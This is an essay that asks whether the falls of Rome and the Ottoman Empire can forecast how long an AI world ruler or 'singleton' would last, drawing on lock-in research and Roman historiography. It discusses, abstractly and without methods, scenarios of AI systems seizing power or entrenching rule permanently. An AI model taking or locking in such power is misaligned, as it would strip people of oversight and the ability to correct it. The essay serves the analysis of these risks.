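# Pitfalls of Drawing Lessons from Imperial Decline for Forecasts of AI Rule

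## The argument from fallen empires to AI rule

An empire is a state that rules several formerly separate peoples or territories from one centre. Scholars disagree about borderline cases, with some going by size and others by whether one people ranks above the rest. Rome, Achaemenid Persia and the Ottoman state, none of which still exists, were empires on any of these definitions.

For about two decades, philosophers and researchers who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether a single AI system, or a government that runs on AI, could rule the whole world for thousands or even millions of years. No such ruler has ever existed, so people on both sides of the question have looked to history for something similar. Empires are the obvious comparison because they also brought many peoples under one authority and seemed permanent to many who lived in them.

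### Two arguments from the same history

The argument from precedent treats the fate of past empires as a forecast:

1. Every empire of the past has broken up.
2. An AI ruler of the world would be a kind of empire.
3. So an AI ruler of the world would break up as well.

The argument from causes starts with the reasons why empires broke up, and it ends in the opposite place:

1. Past empires broke up from causes such as disputed successions, disloyal agents and foreign rivals.
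2. An AI ruler of the world would be free of these causes.
3. So an AI ruler of the world could last.

Westenberg (2026) gives a popular version of the argument from precedent in *The empire always falls*, an essay about the companies that build the largest AI models. Westenberg writes that a citizen of Rome in 117 AD could hardly have pictured the world without the empire, and that the British Empire held about a quarter of the earth's land in 1900 and lost nearly all of it within fifty years. Westenberg then asks why the AI industry should be exempt. The essay disputes the belief that today's leading AI companies will stay on top. Because these companies have several competitors and a sole ruler would have none, the essay supports the argument from precedent only loosely. The economist Robin Hanson comes closer in *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, where he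 asks whether a world government would decay as empires seem to have done.

The argument from precedent rests on the unstated premise that whatever has been true of every empire so far will be true of the next one. Such reasoning is common and often sound. Everyone born before 1850 has died, and we confidently forecast the same for people born in 1990, but partly because we know something about human bodies. If an AI ruler really is an empire, the forecast that its rule will end is strong if empires end because of something inherent in being an empire, and much weaker if past empires ended because of things that happened to them.

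The conclusion that an AI ruler would fall also lacks a date. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI-based institutions could last for millions of years, though even these would eventually meet limits, such as contact with a stronger alien civilisation or the exhaustion of usable resources. If such an institution fell after that long, the rule that every empire falls would still hold, but this would not have helped anyone who had lived under it. The argument from precedent matters only if its conclusion is that an AI ruler would fall within roughly the lifespan of past empires.

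Much of the material for the argument from causes also comes from Finnveden and colleagues. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They list four things that have destabilised the governments of sovereign states, and argue that all four might matter less once AGI exists: intervention from abroad, the ageing and death of rulers, technological or social changes that favour new values, and rebellion from within. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Clare (2024) argues that a dictator with advanced AI might be able to counter external competition, internal resistance and the problem of succession.

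Clare's cases are mostly twentieth-century totalitarian regimes. The examples in *AGI and Lock-in* range from the Aztec empire, which lasted about a century before the Spanish conquest, to Hitler's Reich, which lasted twelve years. Neither work is about empires as such, so anyone who applies this reasoning to Rome or the Ottomans has to check that the causes were the same there.

The second premise of the argument from causes combines three claims that are not equally well supported. A ruler of the whole world has no foreign rivals almost by definition, at least until someone settles space. An AI ruler could plausibly avoid succession crises because software does not age and can exist in many copies. It is harder to show that an AI ruler would be free of disloyal agents. Emperors depended on generals, governors and tax collectors who had their own aims. An AI ruler could give their work to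 other AI systems, but this helps only if those systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intended. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet solved the problem of ensuring this, known as the alignment problem, although they suspect that enough time and effort would produce an adequate solution.

Even if the premise holds, it shows only that an AI ruler *could* last. Finnveden and colleagues say their list of past causes is not exhaustive and is meant to show why past instability is not strong evidence that stability will be impossible. A ruler who escapes every known cause of collapse may still meet an unknown one. A highly simplified calculation in Clare's article gives a chance below 1% of stable totalitarianism, meaning a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia or for ever. So the two arguments do not flatly contradict each other, since someone could accept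 the argument from causes and still expect any actual AI ruler to fall.

Some arguments against a lasting AI ruler don't rely on counting fallen empires. *God Hates Singletons* (2023), an essay in the governance magazine *Palladium*, argues that no mind or state can fully unify itself. Factions cooperate while an outside enemy forces them to, and once the enemy is gone they compete and sometimes fight. This challenges the argument from causes, which treats the absence of foreign rivals as a protection, because in the essay that absence sets the factions against one another.

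### Singleton, AI rule and lock-in

The word "singleton" in the title of the Palladium essay comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Among other powers, that agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

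A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nothing else was strong enough to threaten. It could even form without an ordinary government, if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values. But a government of the whole Earth would not count if there were independent space colonies within reach.

AI rule is a narrower idea, meaning a singleton in which AI systems make or carry out the highest decisions, whether or not those systems serve human aims. It includes an AI system that has taken power for its own purposes. It also includes AI systems that keep enforcing the wishes of a dictator who has died, which is the case that worries Clare.

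No empire has been a singleton. By Clare's figures, the British Empire at its peak held about 25% of the world's land and population, and the Mongols controlled about 20% of the land and 30% of the people. Most of humanity was always outside, and some of those outsiders were rivals. That is one reason to doubt that an AI ruler would be "a kind of empire", as the argument from precedent requires, and there are others. Bostrom describes a machine that the people living under it would hardly notice, because it would only enforce a few background conditions such as security. He also warns against assuming that a singleton must be as rigid and inefficient as large human bureaucracies. At the other extreme, *Singleton*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, notes that a singleton might obliterate civilisation upon coming to power, which would leave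 no provinces to break away.

If a singleton can, by Bostrom's definition, prevent every threat to its existence, then a singleton that rebels overthrow is close to a contradiction in terms, and the argument from causes succeeds by definition. Asking whether an AI ruler could acquire the ability to prevent every threat, and whether it could then keep that ability, avoids this problem. Bostrom thinks that a singleton will probably form, partly because political units have grown over the course of history. He is more cautious about whether it would last, writing that it "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies develop far enough.

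Lock-in concerns outcomes, and there need not be any ruler involved. Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of humanity's long-term future is locked in at a particular time if two conditions hold:

1. Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
2. After that time, the uncertainty is much smaller, because far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability.

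Lock-in is the point after which some important feature of the long-run future, such as who rules or by what values, becomes very unlikely to change. The probability is judged from the viewpoint of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still has to treat things like the weather as random. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because it requires saying for whom the change is impossible, which is awkward when a being was designed not to want the change.

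A singleton can exist without lock-in, since the voters of a world republic could keep changing their minds about almost everything. Lock-in can also happen without a singleton, and Finnveden and colleagues give human extinction as an example. Lock-in does not have to be permanent either. They still speak of a lock-in of values that ends, for example through contact with aliens after a billion years, as long as it lasts at least millions of years and makes a substantial difference to the value of humanity's future.

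### The Roman dates

Rome is the usual example in these debates. Augustus became its first emperor in 27 BC, and by the early second century AD the empire stretched from Britain to Mesopotamia. Five later dates matter for almost any claim about the empire's end.

- 395: The emperor Theodosius I died and left the eastern half of the empire to one son and the western half to the other, a division that proved lasting.
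- 410: The Visigoths, a Gothic people under their leader Alaric, sacked the city of Rome.
- 439: The Vandals, another people who had crossed the frontier, captured Carthage, the chief city of Roman North Africa, on whose taxes and grain the western government relied.
- 476: Odoacer, a commander of barbarian troops in Italy, deposed Romulus Augustulus, by convention the last emperor in the West, and did not replace him.
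- 1453: The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II captured Constantinople, the capital of the eastern empire, which modern historians call Byzantine.

The Roman Empire, counted from Augustus, lasted about 500 years if it ended in 476 and nearly 1,500 if it ended in 1453. Even the longer figure is less than one six-hundredth of a million years, the low end of what the defenders of lock-in have in mind.

### Five steps from empires to AI

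Anyone who wants to get from dates like these to a forecast about AI, by either argument, has to take the same five steps.

1. Decide what counts as an end. An empire can lose its capital, its provinces, its dynasty or its name, and it rarely loses them all in the same year. This step goes wrong when someone picks the event that gives the lifespan they were hoping for.

2. Say what caused the end. The argument from causes does this openly. The argument from precedent does it tacitly, because it assumes that whatever destroyed past empires would also be at work in a world under AI rule. This step goes wrong when someone singles out one cause from several that did their damage only in combination.

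3. Choose the cases. In practice "every empire" means a list that somebody drew up, and what is on the list depends on the definition of an empire and on which states left records. This step goes wrong when the list contains only states that fell, so that there is nothing to compare them with. It is an easy slip: Clare writes that totalitarian regimes have all succumbed sooner or later, and the same article gives the Kim dynasty in North Korea 76 years "and counting".

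4. Draw a rate or a pattern from the cases. The result may be the chance that a state ends in any given year, a cycle of growth and decay, or a short list of causes that keep coming back. This step goes wrong when someone reads a law into a modest number of very dissimilar cases.

5. Carry the result over to an AI ruler. This step goes wrong when someone overlooks a relevant difference, which may be a protection that emperors lacked or a weakness that they never had, such as a flaw that every copy of the same system shares.

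Writers do sometimes acknowledge that the last step is a leap. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one AI project could gain a decisive lead over the rest of the world even without a sudden jump in capabilities. He noted at the top that this was an argument by analogy to historical cases, and at best "one argument among many".

The date chosen for an empire's end affects the rest of the analysis. Someone who ends the Roman Empire in 476 will look for causes in the armies and tax revenue of the fifth-century West. Choosing 1453 instead means writing about the Ottomans and explaining why the eastern half outlived the western by almost a thousand years.

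## Whether Rome fell or was transformed

Historians have argued for half a century about whether the Roman Empire in the West fell at all. Edward Gibbon's *History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776–1788) described a catastrophe, and most popular accounts still follow it. Since the 1970s many scholars have preferred the transformation view, that Roman society changed gradually into the early medieval kingdoms rather than falling. In his blog series *Rome: Decline and Fall?* (2022), the ancient historian Bret Devereaux estimates that most medievalists now take transformation for granted, while most ancient historians have returned to some version of the view that Rome fell.

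The dispute bears on any forecast drawn from Rome, because an empire that turned into something else has no obvious date of death.

### The case for transformation

Peter Brown's *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971) did more than any other book to change historians' minds. Brown treated the years from about 150 to 750 as a distinct period of new beginnings in religion, art and thought. Much of his case rests on this framing. A history that stops at 476 is about the end of a state, but one that continues to 750 and extends east to Iran includes the spread of Christianity and the rise of Islam, which make the removal of an emperor in Italy seem minor. Brown has written that one can tell the history of this religious and cultural revolution "without invoking an intervening catastrophe". *Rome's Fall and Europe's Rise* (2007), a long review article on the dispute, contrasts this claim with his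 critics' views.

The evidence for cultural continuity is strong. Devereaux thinks the end of Roman rule was a disaster for most people, yet he says it is almost trivially easy to find late Roman culture continuing into the early Middle Ages. The Goths, Franks and Burgundians who took over the western provinces were a minority there, and they ruled mostly the same provincials as before. The new kings wanted to look Roman. Odoacer struck gold coins in the name of the eastern emperor Zeno. The Franks still kept circuses for chariot racing at Soissons and Paris in the 570s, according to the archaeologist Sean Kingsley's *The end of the world as they knew it* (2005). In the East the Roman state itself survived, a point Devereaux concedes outright to the transformation side.

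Walter Goffart's *Barbarians and Romans* (1980) concerns politics more than culture. Goffart wanted to explain how armed foreign peoples could settle in Italy, Gaul and Spain with so little recorded protest from the landowners. The usual answer was that they had conquered the land. Goffart argued that the Roman government had changed its military policy, and that the new arrangement worked roughly like this:

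1. The government granted a barbarian group the right to live inside the frontier, together with a share of the tax revenue from the district where it settled.
2. The settlers stopped their attacks and defended the district, since their income now depended on it.
3. Local landowners kept their estates and paid much the same taxes as before, only to a different recipient.
4. Over the decades the settlers' kings became the real rulers, and the central government had less and less left to govern.

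Goffart argued that the western emperors gave their power away, and called the fall of the western empire "an imaginative experiment that got a little out of hand". Some written sources support him. As *Rome's Fall and Europe's Rise* points out, they describe the settlement of the Visigoths in south-western Gaul around 418 as the government's own initiative, and the fifth- and sixth-century writers who discuss the events of 476 blame the senators of Rome for them. Alaric, who sacked Rome in 410, had been an officer in the Roman army, and Devereaux thinks he wanted to extract supplies and recognition from the emperor.

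### The reply of Heather and Ward-Perkins

In 2005 two Oxford historians published books defending the idea that Rome fell. In *The Fall of the Roman Empire*, Peter Heather narrates the years from 376 to 476 and mainly blames outside enemies, above all the Huns. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization*, Bryan Ward-Perkins, who trained as an archaeologist, focuses mostly on the consequences of the fall.

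Heather grants that Roman landowners, laws and ideas survived under the new kings. But in *The Fall of Rome*, a published dialogue between the two (2005), he argues that the central government, which had unified much of western Europe for 500 years, did not survive. He also rejects the claim that the emperors gave land away willingly. By his account, they resisted every immigration after 376 and every later attempt by the settlers to expand, because each lost district meant lost taxes and so a smaller army. The kingdoms that followed had no professional army paid for by large-scale taxation, and Heather regards them as a different kind of state.

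Ward-Perkins accepts that Goffart's treaties existed, but he objects that a treaty could suit the government without suiting the people who had to live with it. Alice Friedemann's notes on the book include his example of the Alans, whom the Roman general Aetius settled in northern Gaul around 442. Some of the inhabitants resisted, and the Alans drove landowners out by force. To the government in Italy, the settlement might have looked like a sensible way to keep a dangerous group busy in a region that probably paid little tax anyway.

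This part of the dispute is factual, so better evidence could in principle settle it. The two sides describe the same events but disagree about how often settlers arrived by agreement and how often by conquest, and they cannot both be right. However, the evidence is thin. *Rome's Fall and Europe's Rise* describes estimates of the number of barbarians as guesswork and argues that nobody can firmly establish the size of the Roman army in the fifth century.

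### The archaeological evidence

In *The Disappearance of Comfort*, an extract from his book, Ward-Perkins (2005) argues that western standards of living dropped so far between the fifth and seventh centuries that "the end of a civilization" is a fair description. This is his main argument, and it does not depend on who started the fighting.

His best evidence is pottery, which hardly ever decays. Pots are heavy, fragile and cheap, so making or carrying one earned little. If good pots still travelled hundreds of miles to peasants' kitchens, then cloth, shoes and tools, which rarely survive in the soil, probably did too. In his example, a peasant in northern Italy might eat off tableware from near Naples, store liquids in a jar from North Africa and sleep under a tiled roof.

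The Romans could produce goods on an enormous scale. Kingsley reports that the kilns at La Graufesenque in southern France fired batches of 30,000 pots at a time. Monte Testaccio, a hill in Rome about 50 metres high, consists entirely of broken oil jars. Ward-Perkins cites an estimate that it contains 53 million jars, which had held around six billion litres of oil. He warns that the hill is a poor guide to ordinary trade because the state organised this supply, and that total production can never be known because excavators find only a sample.

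The economic decline that followed varied by region. In Britain the potter's wheel went out of use in the early fifth century and did not return for almost 300 years. Ward-Perkins concludes that Britain's economy sank well below its level before the Roman conquest, when it already had silver coins and its own pottery industries, and regained that level only around 700. Potters in northern Italy kept using the wheel, but by the seventh century the standard vessel was a simple cooking pot, whereas Roman households had owned jugs, plates, bowls and casseroles. Ward-Perkins finds the decline milder in southern Italy and the Rhineland, where potters still made decent everyday wares, and in North Africa, where workshops exported tableware until late in the seventh century, though to fewer and fewer customers.

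Housing also got worse. A thatched roof has to be completely replaced every thirty years or so, while a tiled one can last for centuries. Many peasants in Roman Italy had tiled roofs, and according to Friedemann's notes, tiles may not have become as common again until the fourteenth or fifteenth century. Wooden houses replaced stone and brick ones, and most floors outside palaces and churches were beaten earth. Small copper coins, which people need for everyday purchases, became scarce in much of the West, and in Britain new coins of any kind disappeared early in the fifth century.

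Kingsley gives Ward-Perkins's averages for the height of cattle as 120 cm in Roman times and 112 cm in the early Middle Ages. Later work confirms that livestock shrank but complicates the timing. Grau-Sologestoa, Ginella and colleagues (2021), in *Animal husbandry between the Roman times and the High Middle Ages*, compared bone measurements from 61 sites in Switzerland and neighbouring parts of France. They found that cattle, sheep and pigs grew larger between the mid-third and fifth centuries, when the western government was in trouble, and smaller over the following centuries. Another study, summarised in *Study reveals size of livestock were at their lowest* (2015), found no significant change in the first centuries after the empire and a minimum between the eighth and ninth centuries. Portugal does not fit the general pattern. Because livestock were smallest about 300 years after 476,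 their decline in size is weak evidence for a sudden collapse.

### What defenders of transformation answer

Their most effective reply concerns geography. James O'Donnell, a historian who sides with Brown, reviewed the two books together in 2005 and judged Ward-Perkins "right as far as he goes", but thought he left out too much of the East. O'Donnell acknowledges that Ward-Perkins knows the eastern evidence and presents it fairly. Across most of the eastern Mediterranean, from central Greece to Egypt, the economy boomed in the fifth and early sixth centuries, with new stone houses in the countryside, plenty of coins and new potteries. Around 600 the cities of the Aegean collapsed almost as abruptly as Britain's economy had two centuries earlier, but the Levant stayed prosperous into the eighth century.

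Ward-Perkins argues that the transformation school has the opposite blind spot. A standard 1999 reference work on late antiquity barely covers the West after the fifth century, which he takes as a silent admission that something there had broken. Of the 36 books that the University of California Press had published in a series on the transformation of the classical world, he counted 30 on religion and ideas and none on the details of material life.

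Some scholars interpret the change in living conditions as a choice or an adaptation. Perhaps the rich stopped building in stone because they had new ways to display their rank, or farmers kept small, hardy animals because nobody was buying beef for cities and armies any more. Grau-Sologestoa and colleagues call the change in livestock an efficient adaptation to new conditions. Ward-Perkins accepts that people made choices but thinks they were mostly making the best of a bad situation. Both can be true, since a farmer may adapt sensibly to the loss of a market and still end up poorer.

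A third defence is that life may have improved for peasants once the tax collectors had gone. After the Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, the survivors had more land each and earned more for their work, so it was reasonable to guess that peasants gained in a similar way after Rome. Devereaux thinks the evidence is against it. Archaeologists who survey the countryside find that the number of settlements in most of the West fell sharply after the third or fourth century, often by half or more, and a survey near Rome that Ward-Perkins cites found a drop of three quarters. Some settlements are probably missing from the count, because wooden houses and villagers with few pots leave little to find, but Devereaux considers the drop too large and too consistent to explain away. According to estimates by Bruce Frier that Devereaux reproduces, Italy had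 7.6 million people in 164 and did not regain that number until about 1250.

The evidence from human bones is less clear. When Devereaux first published his article, he relied on a 2007 study by Willem Jongman in which thigh bones, a guide to height and so to childhood nutrition, became much shorter in the fifth century. He later added a correction. Using a larger dataset, Jongman and two co-authors found in 2019 that people had grown shorter as the Roman population rose and taller again as it fell. They suggest that crowding and long-distance trade spread disease, and that this outweighed the benefits of a better diet. Devereaux is not fully persuaded, because rich Romans often cremated their dead and so left fewer bones to measure. Still, the finding means that living standards need more than one measure, since people under the empire seem to have owned better things but had worse health.

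### Where both sides can be right

Much of the disagreement arises because historians study different things. Heather is mainly interested in political control, Ward-Perkins in the goods ordinary people owned, and Brown in religion and culture. Political control in the West collapsed, material comfort declined at different times in different places, and Christianity flourished, and these claims are compatible.

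The measures influence one another, which limits how far the two views can be reconciled. In the second part of the dialogue, Heather argues that historians are wrong to treat the end of the state as incidental to the history of religion or learning. The western Church had built its lines of authority around the Roman state, and he doubts that the medieval papacy could have arisen if strong western emperors had survived. Well-off families had paid for a classical education because it led to jobs in the imperial bureaucracy, and they lost that reason when the jobs disappeared. Kingsley repeats Ward-Perkins's figure that only 14% of the laymen who witnessed a set of eighth-century Italian charters could sign their names.

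The dispute is about values as well as facts. Ward-Perkins thinks it dangerous to describe every dramatic change as a passage from one valid system to another, because people who do so may not notice that things can go badly wrong. *Late Antiquity*, a chapter in the recent book *Why Rome Fell*, goes further, accusing Brown's followers of treating everything new in the period as good. O'Donnell says that anyone who writes about Rome's decline owes readers an account of the alternative, and that neither Oxford author provides one. This is a fair demand, because "fall" implies a loss compared with something, and whether Rome fell depends on whether the comparison is with the second century, the pre-Roman Iron Age, or an empire that had made peace with its neighbours.

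### The Ottoman decline thesis

By contrast, historians roughly agree on when the Ottoman Empire ended, since the Turkish parliament abolished the sultanate in 1922, but they have largely abandoned an old account of what led to that end.

That account, known as the decline thesis, divides Ottoman history at the death of Sultan Süleyman I in 1566. It holds that before then, capable sultans ran a disciplined army and an honest administration. Afterwards, weak sultans left government to favourites, officials bought their posts, and the janissaries, once an elite infantry, became a hereditary interest group. The system of granting land revenues to cavalrymen in return for service broke down, and the empire fell behind Europe in weapons, trade and science. Bernard Lewis gave an influential version in *Some Reflections on the Decline of the Ottoman Empire* (1958). If the thesis is right, the empire,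 which began around 1300, was in decline for more than half its existence.

From the later twentieth century on, most specialists gave up this picture, partly because it relied on Ottoman writers of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries who complained in advice books for sultans that everything had been better under Süleyman. Cemal Kafadar, in *The Question of Ottoman Decline* (1997–98), was among those who asked why historians should take these complaints at face value. Many of the writers were officials whose own group was losing influence to newcomers, so they had reasons to describe a change in who held power as the ruin of the state.

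Linda Darling, in *Revenue-Raising and Legitimacy* (1996), studied the records of the Ottoman finance department from 1560 to 1660, the century in which decay was supposed to have set in. She found that the administration kept working and changed its methods as its needs changed, for instance by relying more on cash taxes to pay for a different kind of army. Donald Quataert, who had shown that many Ottoman manufacturers survived European competition by moving work into households and employing cheap labour, described in a 2003 article how historians had changed their minds about Ottoman decline. The empire's territorial history does not fit the old chronology either. Ottoman armies retook Baghdad in 1638 and completed the conquest of Crete in 1669, and the first great permanent loss in Europe came with the treaty of Karlowitz in 1699, 133 years after Süleyman's death.

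Parts of the thesis still have defenders. Lewis defended its broad outline in *What Went Wrong?* (2002). Timur Kuran's *The Long Divergence* (2011) argues that the Middle East fell behind western Europe economically because Islamic rules on inheritance and partnership kept businesses small and short-lived, though the book is more about the region and its law than the quality of Ottoman government. Many historians who reject the thesis as a whole still accept that Ottoman armies had become weaker than Russia's by the late eighteenth century. So one can still argue that the empire declined relative to its rivals on some measures and in some periods, but not that it declined continuously from 1566.

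Aggrieved contemporaries and many later scholars mistook a reorganisation of the Ottoman state for the beginning of its collapse, which came more than 350 years later. Anyone who looks for early signs of a ruler's end could make the same mistake.

### Four end dates for Rome

A forecaster using Rome as a data point has to choose one number for how long it lasted. The table gives its duration from Augustus by four measures, each with some support among historians.

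| What is measured | Event taken as the end | End date | Years since 27 BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The religion the state upheld | Suppression of the public pagan cults | 391 | 417 |
| Central control of the West | Odoacer deposes Romulus Augustulus | 476 | 502 |
| Material living standards in Italy | The economy reaches its lowest point | about 600 | about 625 |
| Survival of a Roman state anywhere | Mehmed II captures Constantinople | 1453 | 1,479 |

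The longest lifespan is more than three times the shortest, and every row involves a further choice that could change its date. Emperors had favoured Christianity since Constantine, decades before 391. Measuring living standards in Britain would put the end in the early fifth century and give a lifespan of about 430 years.

Historians who agree that the West fell still disagree about the importance of 476. Ward-Perkins told a reader of the dialogue that he did not find the date particularly significant, because the last emperor had lost almost all effective power long before and another claimant lived on in Dalmatia. Heather defended the date because the last attempts to hold a western empire together failed between 468 and 476. O'Donnell adds that sixth-century writers in Constantinople chose 476 for their own political reasons.

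The last row depends on whether the Byzantine Empire was the Roman Empire. Its rulers said it was, and most historians treat it that way, but Heather prefers to see it as another successor state. His classification shortens Rome's lifespan by nearly a thousand years without any new evidence about the fifth century.

### Which end would count for an AI ruler

When someone says that an AI ruler would fall as Rome did, "fall" could mean that the ruler would lose control, that its values would change, or that a successor would replace it.

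Loss of control is the closest match to what both sides of the argument have in mind. AI rule is a kind of singleton, so it ends when another power can successfully defy the ruler. Historians use a looser standard for empires. The emperors gave up Dacia, in modern Romania, in the 270s and Britain around 410, but historians don't date the empire's end to either loss. A world ruler that permanently lost a region of that size to an independent government would no longer be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, however strong it remained elsewhere. The dates given for the fall of empires are therefore too late to mark a loss of control in this sense.

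A change of values looks more like 391, when the state turned against the gods it had honoured for centuries while the emperor, the army and the tax system stayed in place. Someone who cares about who rules would see no end there, but someone who cares about the lock-in of values would see an important one. The reverse happened in the West, where Christianity carried on under Gothic and Frankish kings after the emperors were gone. If an AI ruler had spread its values as widely, removing it might change less than its opponents hoped. Heather's remarks on the Church suggest some caution, since values that outlast the ruler who promoted them may not keep the same institutions or meaning.

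Replacement by a successor is the hardest of the three to judge. Roman emperors murdered and succeeded one another for centuries, and historians count this as the same empire continuing. An AI system that hands over to a newer version with the same goals seems to be a similar succession. If the newer version has different goals, the handover is closer to 391, even if it went smoothly and every authority approved it. Goffart's account, whether or not it is right about the fifth century, describes another possibility, in which a ruler delegates power bit by bit to agents it needs, under agreements that each make sense at the time, until the agents are in charge. An AI ruler could end this way without any battle, and observers might take years to notice. In 476 Odoacer offered to submit to the emperor in Constantinople, so on paper the empire in the West had only changed emperors.

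Living standards do not correspond to any of the three. The world could grow poorer while an AI ruler remained firmly in control, or richer after its rule had ended. Ward-Perkins's pots and tiles are the best evidence of how much ordinary people can lose when a large political system breaks up, but they cannot show when anyone's rule ended.

A forecaster should choose a measure of when an empire ends before looking at the dates, and apply it to every empire. If the measure is loss of control, the western half of the Roman Empire ended in 476 or a little earlier and the eastern half in 1453, and each end needs its own explanation.

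## One cause or many for the end of Roman rule in the West

Historians have never agreed on why Roman rule in the West ended, which is a problem for anyone who wants to forecast from it. In 1984 the historian Alexander Demandt published *Der Fall Roms* ("The Fall of Rome"), a history of the explanations offered since antiquity. In his review *A. Demandt, Der Fall Roms*, Wirth counts more than 500 opinions in the book from over 400 people, including poets, politicians and philosophers, and adds that very few of them knew the period well. Demandt sorted the opinions into six types, which blamed the rise of Christianity, conflict between rich and poor, exhausted natural resources, the failure of the state, a cycle of growth and decay, or the spread of the Germanic peoples. He also listed 210 causes alphabetically, and writers on Rome still quote the list.

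### Demandt's 210 causes

The English version of Demandt's list, in the University of Washington's *210 Reasons for decline of Roman Empire*, runs from abolition of gods to vulgarisation. Many entries contradict each other. The list includes both communism and capitalism, centralisation and decentralisation, loss of population and population pressure, and militarism and pacifism. Opposites can be true of different places, since Italy might have lacked people while a frontier district had too many, but nobody can accept the whole list as an account of one event. The translation is also unreliable, giving "hypothermia" for Demandt's hyperthermia. Ward-Perkins jokes that hyperthermia could come from too many visits to overheated baths, in a passage quoted in Laudator Temporis Acti's *Explanations for the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (2020).

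Some entries are better evidence about the people who proposed them than about Rome. "Bolshevisation" makes sense only after 1917. Michael Rostovtzeff, a historian who left Russia after the revolution, argued in his 1926 history of the Roman economy that an army of peasants ruined the propertied class of the cities. "Decline of Nordic character" and "Jewish influence" come from the racial theories of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In 1916, when Americans were arguing about immigration, Tenney Frank used the names on Roman tombstones to claim that people of eastern descent had largely replaced the old Roman stock.

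Disease has gone in and out of fashion as an explanation in a similar way. In *Naturalists, Catastrophic Pandemics, and the End of Rome*, Eisenberg (2021) describes how in 1943 Henry Sigerist, a founder of the history of medicine in the United States, blamed plague for the end of Rome, at a time when doctors and scientists were seeking money and prestige for their research. By the middle of the century people thought science had beaten infectious disease, and historians of Rome mostly ignored it. They returned to it after AIDS appeared in the 1980s and Ebola in the 1990s. Eisenberg thinks historians' assumptions had changed much more than the evidence, since almost the only new evidence was ancient DNA.

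A suspicious motive for proposing a cause does not make the cause false. Harper (2016), whose theory relies on climate and disease, admits that each generation sees the past through its own concerns, and thinks this does the past no disservice. Concern about today's climate led scientists to collect data on the ancient climate. But an explanation's popularity is poor evidence of its importance, including among people who write about AI. Those who work on controlling powerful agents will probably favor the explanation that Rome fell because it lost control of its agents.

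Some of the 210 causes have far more evidence behind them than others. Wirth is therefore too pessimistic in thinking that every explanation is an arbitrary selection from them because nobody can wholly refute any of them. The serious explanations divide roughly into those that start inside the empire and those that start outside it.

### Size, cost and civil war

Gibbon famously attributed the decline of Rome to "immoderate greatness", by which he probably meant its armies more than its territory. In his *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West*, the legions pick up the habits of mercenaries in distant wars, overthrow the republic, and then make and unmake emperors. The emperors, afraid for their lives, win the soldiers' favour by relaxing the discipline that had made them formidable, and the army can no longer stop the barbarians when they arrive in force.

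By his own account, Gibbon wrote this essay before 1774, and so before the history that now contains it was published. Ghosh (2012) set out to confirm that date in *Gibbon Observed*. The essay also gives several other causes: the division of the empire between two courts, the weak sons and grandsons of Theodosius, the influence of Christianity on public spirit, and the Huns, whose march west Gibbon traces to upheavals as far away as China. People who quote him in support of a single decisive cause are quoting his summary and leaving out the rest of his argument.

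The word "inevitable" is the weak point of the summary. The empire was at its largest in 117 and lost the West about 360 years later, so if greatness made the fall inevitable, the effect was very slow. Gibbon himself remarks that we should be surprised the empire lasted as long as it did.

The American anthropologist Joseph Tainter gave the idea an economic form in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He defines collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of social complexity", a definition that Stein (2023), in *Plague, Climate Change, and the End of Ancient Civilizations*, quotes. Complexity here means the number of specialised roles and institutions, such as officials, professional soldiers and tax registers. His argument goes like this:

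1. Societies solve problems by adding complexity, and complexity has to be paid for every year.
2. They tend to adopt the cheap and effective solutions first, so each later addition costs more and achieves less.
3. In time a society spends almost everything it has on maintaining itself and keeps no reserve.
4. A shock that it could once have absorbed then breaks it, and some of its people may find that they are no worse off under a simpler system with lower taxes.

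Rome suits this argument well. Early conquests paid for themselves, and after the Romans seized the Macedonian treasury in 167 BC they stopped collecting the regular war tax from citizens in Italy. Once the conquests ended, the government had to pay for garrisons and officials out of each year's harvest. Emperors covered the gap by putting less silver in the coins. The denarius was almost pure silver under Augustus and less than 5% silver by the late 260s. Diocletian and Constantine then restored order with a larger army and bureaucracy and heavier taxes.

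Although chemists can measure the silver, nobody can measure what the empire gained from an additional official in 350, so the claim that returns were falling is an interpretation of the rising costs. Heather also disputes that the economy was exhausted. In *Why Did Rome Fall?*, a set of short answers in *History Today* by Lea Niccolai and three other historians, he writes that the empire's total output peaked in the fourth century.

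In *How Rome Fell* (2009), the military historian Adrian Goldsworthy puts most of the blame on civil war. After 217 the empire rarely went ten years without a violent struggle for the throne. It had no settled rule of succession, and any general with a successful army could claim to be emperor. According to the literature survey in the draft paper *Economic Collapse as Deinstitutionalization Process*, the Senate recognised 20 emperors between 235 and 284, while another 20 claimed the title without its approval.

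Goldsworthy thinks that civil wars did as much damage indirectly as through the battles themselves. Emperors who feared their own generals split up commands, divided provinces and separated military from civilian office, so that nobody else had enough power to rebel. This also left no official with enough power to deal with a crisis quickly. For example, after Vandals, Alans and Sueves crossed the Rhine into Gaul in 406, the army in Britain proclaimed its own emperor, Constantine III, and took him across the Channel. The government in Italy put more effort into defeating him than into expelling the invaders, who moved on into Spain in 409.

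In the dialogue with Ward-Perkins, Heather answers that civil war was nothing new. Rome had always had trouble sharing power over so large an area, yet it had survived for centuries. He adds in *Why Did Rome Fall?* that fourth-century rivals fought to control the whole system, not to break away from it.

### Huns, drought and disease

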